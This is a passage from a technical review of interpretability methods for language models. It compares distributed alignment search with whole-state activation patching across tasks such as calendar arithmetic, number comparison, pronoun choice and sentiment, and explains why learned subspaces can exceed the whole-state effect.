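To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each layer-18 MLP neuron's output lies in the DAS subspace for the sum in plain addition. They selected the 28 neurons with an overlap above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. These make up about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that MLP. The researchers then set either these neurons or all the others to zero, with the following effect on accuracy, in per cent:

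| Task | No change | Only the 28 neurons left | The 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92 | 90 | 41 |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81 | 78 | 37 |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93 | 81 | 51 |
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 95 | 86 | 24 |

Removing the other 99.8 per cent of the neurons did much less damage than removing these 28, so disturbing the layer doesn't by itself explain the losses in the last column. But accuracy on months was still 37 per cent without the 28 neurons, compared with 8 per cent for guessing, so they aren't the whole mechanism. When only the 28 neurons were left, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

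The neurons fall into groups that respond with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Each neuron multiplies two quantities that it reads from the activation. In the hours task, 17 of the neurons read one quantity mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. For one of these 17, the first quantity is large when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when the offset has remainder 1 after division by 5. The outputs within a group add up to a vector that points to the correct remainder.

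Two of the neurons have a period of 2, so they should help the model tell odd sums from even ones. When the researchers removed only those two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

### How much depends on the trained subspaces

Only DAS shows that the last position holds the starting month separately from the offset. The neurons that read one input for each factor don't independently confirm this, because the researchers identified them by their overlap with the DAS subspaces for the two inputs. The whole-state patches at layer 15 provide evidence for the offset that doesn't depend on DAS.

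The model's use of ordinary sums is much better supported. The transfer experiments use DAS subspaces, but their success depends on whether the sum from one task makes sense in another, and nobody trained the subspaces for that. The neuron experiments also started from a DAS subspace, but the test itself set neurons to zero and measured accuracy on unpatched questions, without using a subspace.

The evidence for the circles comes from probes, steering and neurons, but these sources are not fully independent. The probes read an activation that the 28 neurons have just contributed to, so a neuron that responds with period 5 will tend to write in a direction that a period-5 probe can read. The parity experiment is more convincing because it tested a specific prediction about the model's errors.

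The researchers did not examine how later layers turn 14 into February. They tested only one model. They also used only questions that count forwards, so the model might use another method for questions such as "four months before July".

### Comparing two numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, patching two dimensions out of 3,584 had nearly the same effect as patching the whole state, and was more precise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to name the larger of two two-digit numbers. For example, the base pair is (12, 61), with the answer 61, and the source pair is (99, 61), with the answer 99. After a successful patch, the model answers 12 for the base pair, because the patch transfers the information that the first number is larger, but not the number 99. The study therefore counts a patch as successful if the answer starts with the first digit of the smaller number in the base pair.

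At the position of the first number in layer 13, patching the whole state succeeded in only 7.2 per cent of cases, while patching one direction trained with DAS succeeded in 94 per cent. This gap is a success for DAS but also a reason for caution, because the whole state includes that direction. Training twice from different starting points gave almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.99), so the result was at least stable. With 16 training examples, one direction scored 100 per cent in training but 69 per cent on new pairs, so the researchers used 128 examples.

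One attention head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second. There, the activation holds each number along its own direction, and the two directions span a plane. Patching just this plane gave the following results, in per cent:

| Patch at the second number, layer 14 | First number differs | Second number differs | Second number differs, whole answer scored |
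|---|---|---|---|
| Plane (2 dimensions) | 81.0 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| Whole state | 82.5 | 98.5 | 11.5 |

Judged by the first digit alone, the plane seems to contain nearly everything that matters. The last column shows that copying the whole state also transfers unwanted information about digits. In one example, the base was (55, 33) and the source was (55, 70), so the correct answer after the patch was 33. When the researchers copied the whole state, the model answered 30. Qwen splits numbers into digits, and the patch replaced the activation at the second digit of 33 with the one at the second digit of 70. The model then wrote the 3 from the base and the 0 from the source. Patching only the plane usually doesn't overwrite the digit information.

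The researchers found the plane's two directions separately. One comes from DAS on the output of the attention head, and the other is the first principal component of the layer-13 activations. They avoided DAS for the second direction because the one it found partly held the result of the comparison instead of the second number. That direction is an example of a subspace that scores well but represents something other than the intended variable.

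They also found 12 MLP neurons that carry out much of the comparison. Some in layer 14 compare numbers within a limited range, and those in layer 15 combine the results. When the researchers held these neurons at their base values, patching the plane became much less effective. This connects the plane to later steps of the computation, but it doesn't show that the model needs the plane. The researchers claim only that changing the plane is sufficient to change the answer.

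### Changing one digit of a sum

Whole-state maps can have very sharp boundaries and still leave much unexplained. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) studied how Llama-3-8B adds numbers of up to three digits, where the model writes the sum as a single token. Copying the state at the last position never transferred the source prompt's answer at layers up to 16, and always did from layer 17 onwards. Switching off attention from layer 17 onwards reduced accuracy to almost zero, while switching it off from layer 18 onwards had almost no effect. Everything the model needs has therefore reached the last position by the end of layer 17. As with the weekdays, this doesn't establish that the model has finished adding by then.

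Yan then looked for directions that would change one digit of the answer. If the sum is 423, subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the one for a 5 should make the model answer 453. Yan computed each direction from sums with the same hundreds digit, subtracting the mean activation for the other tens digits from the mean for the chosen one. The edits worked on sums with that hundreds digit but mostly failed on sums with a different one. There doesn't seem to be a single direction that means "the tens digit is 5" in every sum.

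Rotating the directions to fit the new hundreds digit largely restored their effect, while random rotations and rotations meant for a different hundreds digit did not. But Yan fitted each rotation using the directions learned with the new hundreds digit. In closely related sets of directions, the rotated directions had an average cosine of at least 0.99 with the ones they were fitted to, so edits using them were almost certain to work. The result is good evidence that the sets have the same shape, but it isn't a separate test of whether the model uses that shape.

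Juan and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on Gemma4-12B, which can read a problem as text or from an image. They trained a 22-dimensional subspace for each combination of input type and operation (addition or subtraction). When they applied a subspace trained on text to images, or the reverse, for the same operation, it recovered 53.2 per cent of the effect of the subspace trained on the type of input being tested. With a fitted rotation and a change of scale, the share rose to 91.4 per cent. They did not use the test problems in the fit.

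Gemma4-12B writes numbers one digit at a time, but it has evidently computed more of the answer than the digit it is about to write. The researchers divided each subspace into 9 dimensions that the final matrix uses to choose between the ten digits and 13 that it doesn't use directly. They then patched only those 13 before the model started its answer. If the base answer is 52 and the source answer is 57, this should keep the 5 and change the next digit from 2 to 7. For pairs that share a first digit, the next digit matched the source in 77.6 per cent of cases, and the first digit nearly always stayed the same.

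### Three ways to choose a pronoun

Subspaces can also help to test whether supposedly different mechanisms are really separate, as in a study of pronouns by Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. A typical prompt introduces a technician who uses "they", then a customer who uses "she", and asks for the technician's pronoun in a further sentence. The model could choose it in three ways:

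- by remembering which pronoun belongs to the technician ("they")
- by repeating the most recent pronoun ("she")
- by following a stereotype about technicians ("he").

The researchers built pairs of prompts in which two of these mechanisms point to the same source and the third points to a different one. They then used Boundless DAS to learn a subspace for each mechanism in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and tested every subspace on all three sets of pairs.

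The recency subspace behaved differently from the other two. In Gemma-2-9B, on the pairs designed to isolate recency, it scored 99 per cent, while the subspace for the technician's own pronoun scored 26 and the stereotype subspace 14. On the pairs designed to isolate stereotypes, the recency subspace scored 0 per cent, the own-pronoun subspace 44 and the stereotype subspace 70. In most models, the other two subspaces tended to do well or badly on the same pairs, possibly because both mechanisms start from the occupation and retrieve a pronoun linked to it. Training a subspace for each of the three hypotheses therefore didn't produce three clearly separate mechanisms.

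Trinley and colleagues also report that a mixture of the three mechanisms accounts for 91 to 99.5 per cent of the models' behaviour. To get this figure, they copied whole states, recorded the resulting probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", and fitted a formula to them. The percentage measures how similar the fitted probabilities are to the recorded ones, not how accurate the models are. For this result, the trained subspaces served only to suggest which layers to patch in the smaller models. A formula that used only the technician's own pronoun still scored at least 86 per cent in nine of the ten models they tested this way, so a high score is not strong evidence for all three mechanisms.

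Their experiments on attention heads are a more direct test. They looked for heads that helped the model give the technician's pronoun even when the customer's came later. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off 11 of these heads reduced accuracy from 80 to 16 per cent, while switching off 11 random heads made no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure lowered accuracy by only 4 points, no more than switching off random heads did, so the computation must be spread more widely in that model or done in another way.

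## Why part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole

Published DAS scores for a subspace often exceed those for whole-state patching, sometimes by a factor of two or three. This can seem surprising, because whole-state patching copies everything that the source input changed at a site, including whatever a patch of any subspace would copy.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested seven ways of choosing a single direction on 29 tasks about English grammar, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One task has pairs such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" and "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". The sentence with "No" can continue with "any", and the one with "The" continues with "some". The score is the change in the log odds of the two continuations at the best position in each layer, averaged over layers.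 DAS scored 5.16 on this task in Pythia-31m, and whole-state patching scored 2.09. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated from the benchmark's published tables that DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as much as whole-state patching, depending on model size.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) trained a single direction for the sentiment of a movie review. Patching it in Pythia-1.4b produced 109.8 per cent of the total effect. Their code patches every position of a layer, and patching the whole state at all those positions always gives exactly 100 per cent.

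Researchers usually treat a larger effect as stronger evidence that they have found the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz define the excess as the difference between the effect of a learned direction and the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. They ask whether this excess comes from the network or from how the direction was trained.

### The parts add up to the whole

Their answer starts from the linear approximation behind attribution patching, G ≈ g · Δ, where g is the gradient of the log odds z. Patching a single direction p of length 1 moves the activation by (p · Δ) p instead of Δ, so its effect is

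e(p) ≈ (g · p)(p · Δ).

Now take a complete set of directions p₁, p₂, …, pₙ at right angles to each other, one for each dimension of the activation. The parts of Δ along these directions add up to Δ, so the effects add up too:

e(p₁) + e(p₂) + … + e(pₙ) ≈ g · Δ ≈ G.

The same holds for larger orthogonal subspaces. If whole-state patching raises z by 6 and patching one direction raises it by 8, patching everything except that direction would lower z by 2. A part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest of the change moves the output back towards the base answer. This holds whether the direction comes from DAS, a probe or random sampling.

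This first-order result ignores curvature. Tanyel and Ayvaz reduce the resulting error by taking the gradient halfway between the base and source activations instead of at the base.

### An example with two numbers

DAS can find a subspace with a larger effect than the whole activation without filtering out anything that opposes the variable. In an example from the same paper, an activation consists of two numbers. The source input raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so Δ = (1, 0). The output depends equally on both numbers, so g = (1, 1).

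| What is patched | Change to the activation | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The variable lies along (1, 0), and patching that direction has the same effect as patching the whole state. Patching the slanted direction in the third row has a larger effect. It copies most of the change in the first number and, because it is slanted, also raises the second number by 0.354. The input never changes the second number, but the output depends on it, so z rises further. The last row patches the rest of Δ, which mainly undoes the rise in the second number. Its effect is negative only because the slanted direction splits the change unnaturally, not because anything in the network opposes the variable.

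The direction with the largest effect is thus a worse description of the variable than the direction with an effect of 1. If the output depended only on the second number, with g = (0, 1), patching the whole state would not change z, but patching only the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still raise z by 0.5. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* attributes this pattern to dormant directions.

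### The range of effects that a direction can have

For a whole task, Tanyel and Ayvaz collect the effects of all possible directions in one matrix:

M = average over pairs of ½ (g Δᵀ + Δ gᵀ).

It has one row and one column for each number in the activation. An entry on the diagonal is the average effect of patching that number alone. The other entries record combinations, in which the input changes one number and the output depends on another. The average effect of patching any direction p is pᵀ M p. Three properties of M matter here:

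- The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is the effect of whole-state patching.
- The largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect that any single direction can have, and its eigenvector is the direction that has it.
- The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest average effect, which can be negative.

In the example, the rows of M are (1, ½) and (½, 0). The trace is 1 and the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207, as in the table. For a subspace of k dimensions, the maximum is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues.

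For a single pair of inputs, the largest eigenvalue is

½ (g · Δ + |g| |Δ|),

which is greater than g · Δ unless g and Δ point in exactly the same direction. That would be a remarkable coincidence in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For any one pair, then, some direction almost always beats the whole state.

Over many pairs, it depends on how much they have in common. If every pair contrasts the same two answers, the gradients at the readout (the last layer's output at the last position) are nearly parallel. The maximum then depends only on the angle θ between the shared gradient and the average change in the activation:

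maximum / whole = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

The formula gives 1 at 0 degrees, 1.21 at 45 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. In 13 real models, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives 3.3. Most of the change the input makes to the final activation is therefore irrelevant to the choice between the two answers, so replacing only the part along a slanted direction can have a much larger effect than replacing the whole activation.

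If the pairs contrast many different answers, patching a single direction can have a smaller effect than patching the whole activation. Suppose one pair has g = Δ = (1, 0) and another has g = Δ = (0, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on both, but no single direction has an average effect above ½. Something similar happens in indirect object identification (IOI) with twenty different names. In every model that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, the best single direction stayed below the total effect T, and DAS with one dimension reached only about 0.15 to 0.23 T. With 16 dimensions, DAS also exceeded T on this task, at 1.13 to 1.60 T.

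### How the loss chooses within the range

The network and the inputs determine which effects are possible. Which of them a trained direction has depends on the loss.

DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability of the source's answer. This loss reaches zero only if the patched model gives that answer a probability of 1, which the model rarely does even on the source input. Suppose there are only two possible answers and z is −4 on the base and 4 on the source, so T is 8. A patch that brings z to 4 matches the source run and gives the source's answer a probability of 98.2 per cent, for a loss of 0.018. A patch that brings z to 8 lowers the loss to 0.0003. Training therefore keeps increasing z past the value that the source input produces, which moves the learned direction towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Tigges and colleagues trained their direction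 to maximise the logit difference itself, an objective that never levels off.

Training with a squared error, (effect − T)², instead pushes the effect towards T. For the patch that brings z to 8, the effect is 12 and the error is 16, so training reduces the effect to 8. Other methods, such as a linear probe or the difference between two averages, choose a direction from the activations without running a patch, so they don't favour a larger effect. If all pairs change the activation along one line, patching along the difference of averages has the same effect as patching the whole state, to first order.

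### Results at the readout

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks from six published sources, including CausalGym, RAVEL's facts about cities and other entities, IOI and movie reviews. They intervened at the readout, where whole-state patching gives exactly T. For each of several losses, they trained a single DAS direction from the same three random starting points and measured its effect on separate test pairs. They excluded combinations of model and task with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168.

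When DAS was trained with cross-entropy, its effect exceeded T in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, and the median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 T, depending on the model. When it was trained with squared error to match T, the median distance from T was 3.0 per cent. A third loss, which compares the patched model's whole next-token distribution with the source run's, gave median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 T. The site, data and starting points were the same, so the choice of loss must explain the difference. Training for longer changed the cross-entropy results little.

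The angle, computed from the training pairs before any direction was trained, also predicted the maximum effect. In tasks with two answers, the median error was 2.1 to 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final logits and so departs further from a linear approximation.

In 28 of the exceptions, a direction with an effect above T existed but minimizing cross-entropy did not find one. Of these, 27 came from a set of tasks in which every base sentence should continue with "ever", a word to which the models gave a typical probability of only 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. Making an unlikely word even less likely raises the log odds a lot but barely changes the probability of the source's answer, so it barely lowers the cross-entropy. These failures would be expected if the loss determines the effect.

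The researchers tested two of the other possible explanations for the excess. One is that the inputs differ in a second feature that really does push the output back. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, the subject may change from "minister" to "senators", which changes the noun as well as its number. On new pairs that differed only in number, the median effect of DAS was 1.20 to 2.14 T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 T on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00 T.

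Overfitting to the specific training examples does not seem to explain the excess, because DAS still exceeded T on unseen IOI sentence templates in all 13 models tested, and on new RAVEL prompts in 223 of 224 cases. A slanted direction that works for one sentence works for others like it, so testing on similar held-out pairs cannot remove the excess. Larger changes to the test sentences often did remove it. The median effect fell to 0.45 T on new grammatical constructions, and to 0.83 T for a sentiment direction moved to another template. In those tests, even the best direction from the training pairs often no longer exceeded T.

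In larger models, replacing part of an activation can exceed the effect of replacing the whole by a wider margin. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the effect of cross-entropy DAS grew by 16 to 29 per cent as a multiple of T, and the maximum possible effect grew by 24 to 41 per cent.

Accuracy scores such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) often don't show the excess, because they don't measure how far the output moves. In 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded T, both DAS and whole-state patching were right on every test pair. Where the scores differed, the intervention with the larger effect usually scored higher. The median accuracy per model was 0.96 to 1.00 for cross-entropy and 0.86 to 0.94 for the squared error, even though the squared error came much closer to the effect of the source input.

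### Results inside the network

At a single position in a middle layer, the reference is G, the measured effect of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at every region of the sentence in every second layer of six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 (90 per cent) of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach, with a median excess of 0.14 T.

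Patching a single site may underestimate what the site contributes, so the researchers also patched each site together with one other region of the same layer and measured how much the site added. They used this value whenever it was larger on the training pairs than the effect of patching the site alone, and called the result the effect in the site's best context. DAS still had a larger effect at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even in the best context. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T.

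The excess is very large at some sites. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the DAS direction has an effect of 0.86 T, while patching the whole state has an effect of only 0.09 T.

To find out how, the researchers repeated each patch with frozen attention. They stored every attention weight from the base run and made the later layers of the patched run use them. The patch could still change what each position passes on, but not how much the other positions attend to it. Freezing attention reduced the effect of DAS at the verb from 0.86 to 0.09 T. Nearly all of the excess came from making later positions attend to a word that would otherwise have received little attention.

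The same geometry applies to attention scores. A head's attention score for a position depends on the activation there, so the score has a gradient, a, with respect to that activation. Whole-state patching changes the score by about a · Δ. Patching a direction p changes it by about (a · p)(p · Δ), which can be as large as ½ (a · Δ + |a| |Δ|). Even when a · Δ = 0, so that whole-state patching barely changes the score, patching a direction between a and Δ can raise it. The softmax amplifies large changes. If a position has an attention weight of 0.01, raising its score by 2 increases the weight only to 0.07, but raising it by 6 increases the weight to 0.80.

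Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58 per cent of the summed excess of DAS. Whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its summed effect, so freezing does not disable patches in general. In tasks like the one with "No" and "any", freezing removed a median of 57 to 72 per cent of the DAS effect per model, compared with 16 to 26 per cent in agreement tasks. At the last position of the sentence, where the model produces its answer, the excess can remain even when attention is frozen.

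The linear theory is less reliable here than at the readout. At 4,894 sites, DAS exceeded the theory's maximum, the largest eigenvalue of M, mostly through attention. The predicted and actual excess had a mean rank correlation of 0.62. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, since both effects are measured directly.

Changing the target of the loss again changed the result. Training with a squared error loss whose target was T, which most single sites do not produce, gave effects a median of 0.09 T above whole-state patching. With G as the target, the same loss gave effects close to G. Training is expected to bring the effect close to the target, so this doesn't show that the direction is the right one. A comparison without training is more convincing. In every task except IOI, the researchers used two directions, the difference between the two classes' average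 activations and the average gradient of z. Patching along these directions gave 0.88 and 0.93 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times that effect. A direction can therefore exceed whole-state patching without an optimiser if it combines what the input changes with what the output depends on.

### What the CausalGym ranking measures

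Arora and colleagues were already concerned that DAS might be too powerful, since it was the only one of their methods that trained on the model's output. They added a control task with the same sentences but arbitrary answers, so that, for example, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". A direction that represents gender should have little influence on these words. The difference between a method's score on the real task and on the control is its selectivity. These are the averages for Pythia-6.9b:

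| Method | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the highest score but is less selective than a linear probe. A method's selectivity can exceed its score if it has a negative effect on the arbitrary words. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the outputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published selectivity of DAS by that of whole-state patching, and the median ratio was above 1 only in the two smallest of the nine models.

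A second warning is that DAS also finds effects in untrained networks. Arora and colleagues followed Pythia-1b through training and found that DAS had an effect at every stage, even with the initial random weights, which cannot have learned any grammar. In their LLaMA model with random weights, Wu and colleagues found a subspace that made the model output "dog" or "give" instead of "yes" or "no". That subspace failed completely in a second network with different random weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports near-perfect IIA in random networks when non-linear maps replace rotations. The formula for a single pair helps explain why a random network can show an effect. Even if g · Δ is zero, so that replacing the whole state does nothing, the best direction still has an effect of ½ |g| |Δ|.

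Both controls apply to a whole task or a whole network, so neither can show whether the network uses a particular site. To test individual sites, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models, at every layer. DAS's lead came entirely from its larger effect at the positions where it did best, not from finding better places to intervene. Whole-state patching, in its best context, had about the same effect at those positions as at its own best positions. With the token-position error in the benchmark's code corrected, retrained DAS still scored a median of 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as whole-state patching, so that error doesn't explain the gap either.

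In the benchmark, Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how Pythia-1b handles "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", and concluded that the information about the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching confirms this in the rebuilt maps. Its largest effect is at "No" up to layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at "has" up to layer 8, and at the main verb from layer 9. In layers 6 to 8, however, the largest effect in the DAS map is still at "No", which Arora and colleagues did not discuss. The DAS effect there is 1.1 to 1.4 T, compared with at most 0.06 T for whole-state patching, and freezing attention removes at least 97 per cent of it. Someone who relied on the DAS map alone could conclude that the model still uses the activation at "No" in those layers, when it has almost stopped doing so.

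### The sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues trained their directions on reviews built from the template "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it. Conclusion: This movie is". In Pythia-1.4b, a logistic regression probe reached 71.1 per cent of the total effect, the difference of means 73.9 per cent, and DAS 109.8 per cent. DAS with two or three dimensions did no better, at about 110 per cent.

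Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on seven models, with three training runs each. For Pythia-1.4b they got 114.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 85.0 to 137.4. The interval is wide because there are only 22 to 28 test prompts per model, and because it accounts for the published figure being the best of 24 layers. Both the published 109.8 per cent and 100 per cent are well inside the interval, so this result cannot establish that DAS had a larger effect than replacing the whole state. The intervals for five other models also included 100 per cent, and the one for Qwen2.5-0.5B was entirely below it. The highest score was 198.8 per cent, in Pythia-410m. Its interval included 100 per cent only because of a small-sample correction that the researchers chose after seeing the first run.

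This case is also a less direct test of the theory than the others. The code trains the direction by patching only the adjective but evaluates it by patching every position, so training never optimized the direction for the intervention that produced the published score.

On real one-sentence reviews, the direction still produced 47.0 per cent of the total effect and reversed the model's judgement in 53.5 per cent of cases. The probe produced 30.8 per cent of the total effect. The two- and three-dimensional versions, which had matched the single direction on the template, fell to 42.8 and 35.9 per cent. Results on new kinds of text distinguish these subspaces much better than scores a few points above 100 per cent on the template.

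### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports a learned effect should compare it with whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching in the site's best context, with a confidence interval. If the site is a whole layer or the readout, this effect is T and needs no separate measurement.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the loss selected, and do not treat it as additional evidence about the site.
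3. If the learned direction has a clear positive effect but whole-state patching does not, do not conclude that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with frozen attention in every case. For each test pair, the check takes at most five runs with a patch and needs no gradients. Here it is applied to movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of T:

| Site | DAS | Whole state, best context | Ratio | DAS, attention frozen |
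|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

DAS alone makes "cherished" at layer 10 look more important than "sweet" at layer 8, but replacing the whole state has less than a fifth as much effect for "cherished" as for "sweet".

A ratio below 1, as in the first row, is not evidence against a method. The reference may include an effect that the site has only in combination with another region, and patching a direction alone cannot reproduce that effect. Patching a direction for one variable should also have a smaller effect than patching the whole activation if other information at the site favours the same answer.

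The check also misses any effect that depends on earlier tokens or on three regions together, because it patches only the last token of each region and at most two regions at a time. Inside the network, the researchers tested only single directions, mostly in small models.

The comparison also assumes that the predicted answer is the source's own answer, which is true of the tasks here but not of experiments that try to isolate one variable among several. In the calendar questions, for example, Feucht and colleagues could replace the starting day alone by patching a subspace, but not by patching the whole state at the same position. The failure of whole-state patching in this case is not evidence against the subspace.

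The check's main limitation is that it measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the variable. An excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove it right either, since in a small linear network from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a deliberately misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

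## Whether a subspace intervention uses a pathway the model normally uses

A patch can produce the predicted answer, with an effect no larger than that of patching the whole state, and still work through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, calls this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search (DAS) have replied that there is no illusion. The two groups agree on most of the measurements but disagree about how to interpret them.

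### How two unrelated directions can make a patch succeed

Makelov and colleagues' argument goes like this:

1. Patching along a direction v adds (v · Δ) v to the base activation. This can change the output only if the two inputs differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v.
2. A direction that the model uses to carry the variable has both properties, so it is tempting to treat a successful patch as proof of such a direction.
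3. But v can get the two properties from different sources. Along a disconnected direction, the inputs differ but later layers ignore the difference. A dormant direction is one that later layers read, but that has the same value for both inputs.
4. Patching either of these alone does nothing. Later layers ignore the change along the disconnected direction, and along the dormant direction there is no difference to copy.
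5. Patching along their sum turns the difference along the disconnected direction into a change along the dormant one, and later layers respond to that.

Let u be the disconnected direction and w the dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles. With v = (u + w)/√2, and w · Δ = 0 because w is dormant, the patch adds

(v · Δ) v = ½ (u · Δ)(u + w).

The part along u has no effect on later layers, which leaves a change of ½ (u · Δ) along w. No ordinary input of the task produces such a change. If v is closer to one of the two directions, at an angle α from u, the factor ½ becomes cos α sin α, which is smaller. Training that rewards a larger effect should therefore push v towards an equal mixture of u and w.

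The paper's example is a network with three hidden neurons that outputs its input x. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the neurons hold (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 0 + x = x. Neuron 1 is disconnected, neuron 2 is dormant, and neuron 3 carries x to the output. Here the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5:

| Patch | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
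| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) adds 2 to each of the first two neurons. Neuron 2, which is 0 in every normal run, now contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the output. Neuron 3, the only neuron that normally carries x to the output, keeps its base value of 1, so the output is 4 + 1 = 5.

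The last row suggests a way to detect the problem. Patching the whole plane that contains (1, 1, 0) has no effect, because each neuron receives its own source value and a difference in one neuron doesn't change the other.

### A direction in an MLP that the task hardly uses

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and Name Mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal. At the last token, they trained one DAS direction for this name order in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the 3,072 hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task.

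A matrix turns the activity of those 3,072 neurons into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Its null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activity along them doesn't affect the MLP's output. The researchers split the MLP direction into parts inside and outside the null space, and patched along each. If the direction works by combining a disconnected part with a dormant one, patching only along the part outside the null space should have little effect.

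Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so they made a comparable split using three Name Mover heads, which together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one, and how often the model switched to the repeated name, both as percentages. A fall above 100% means the preference reversed on average. The test prompts used new names, objects, places and wording.

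| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its part inside the null space | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its part that Name Movers read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Its remaining part | 13.9 | 0.4 |

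Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but replacing one direction in it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's null-space part was left out, even though that part cannot have any effect by itself. The null-space part and the remainder had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, in one order or the other, close to the equal mixture predicted by the theory. Along the direction that Name Movers respond to, the MLP's output hardly differed between the two name orders in normal runs but differed strongly after the patch.

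The researchers also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the original one. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, although it receives the name order from the residual stream. Whether such a direction exists therefore depends on the layer's position in the model, and finding one is weak evidence about what the layer has learned.

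Using a subspace with more dimensions doesn't solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62 per cent. Patching its null-space and other parts as separate directions, the equivalent of patching neurons 1 and 2 together, lowered it by only 17 per cent. In the residual stream, the same change had little effect on the reduction, which was 190 per cent before and 200 per cent after.

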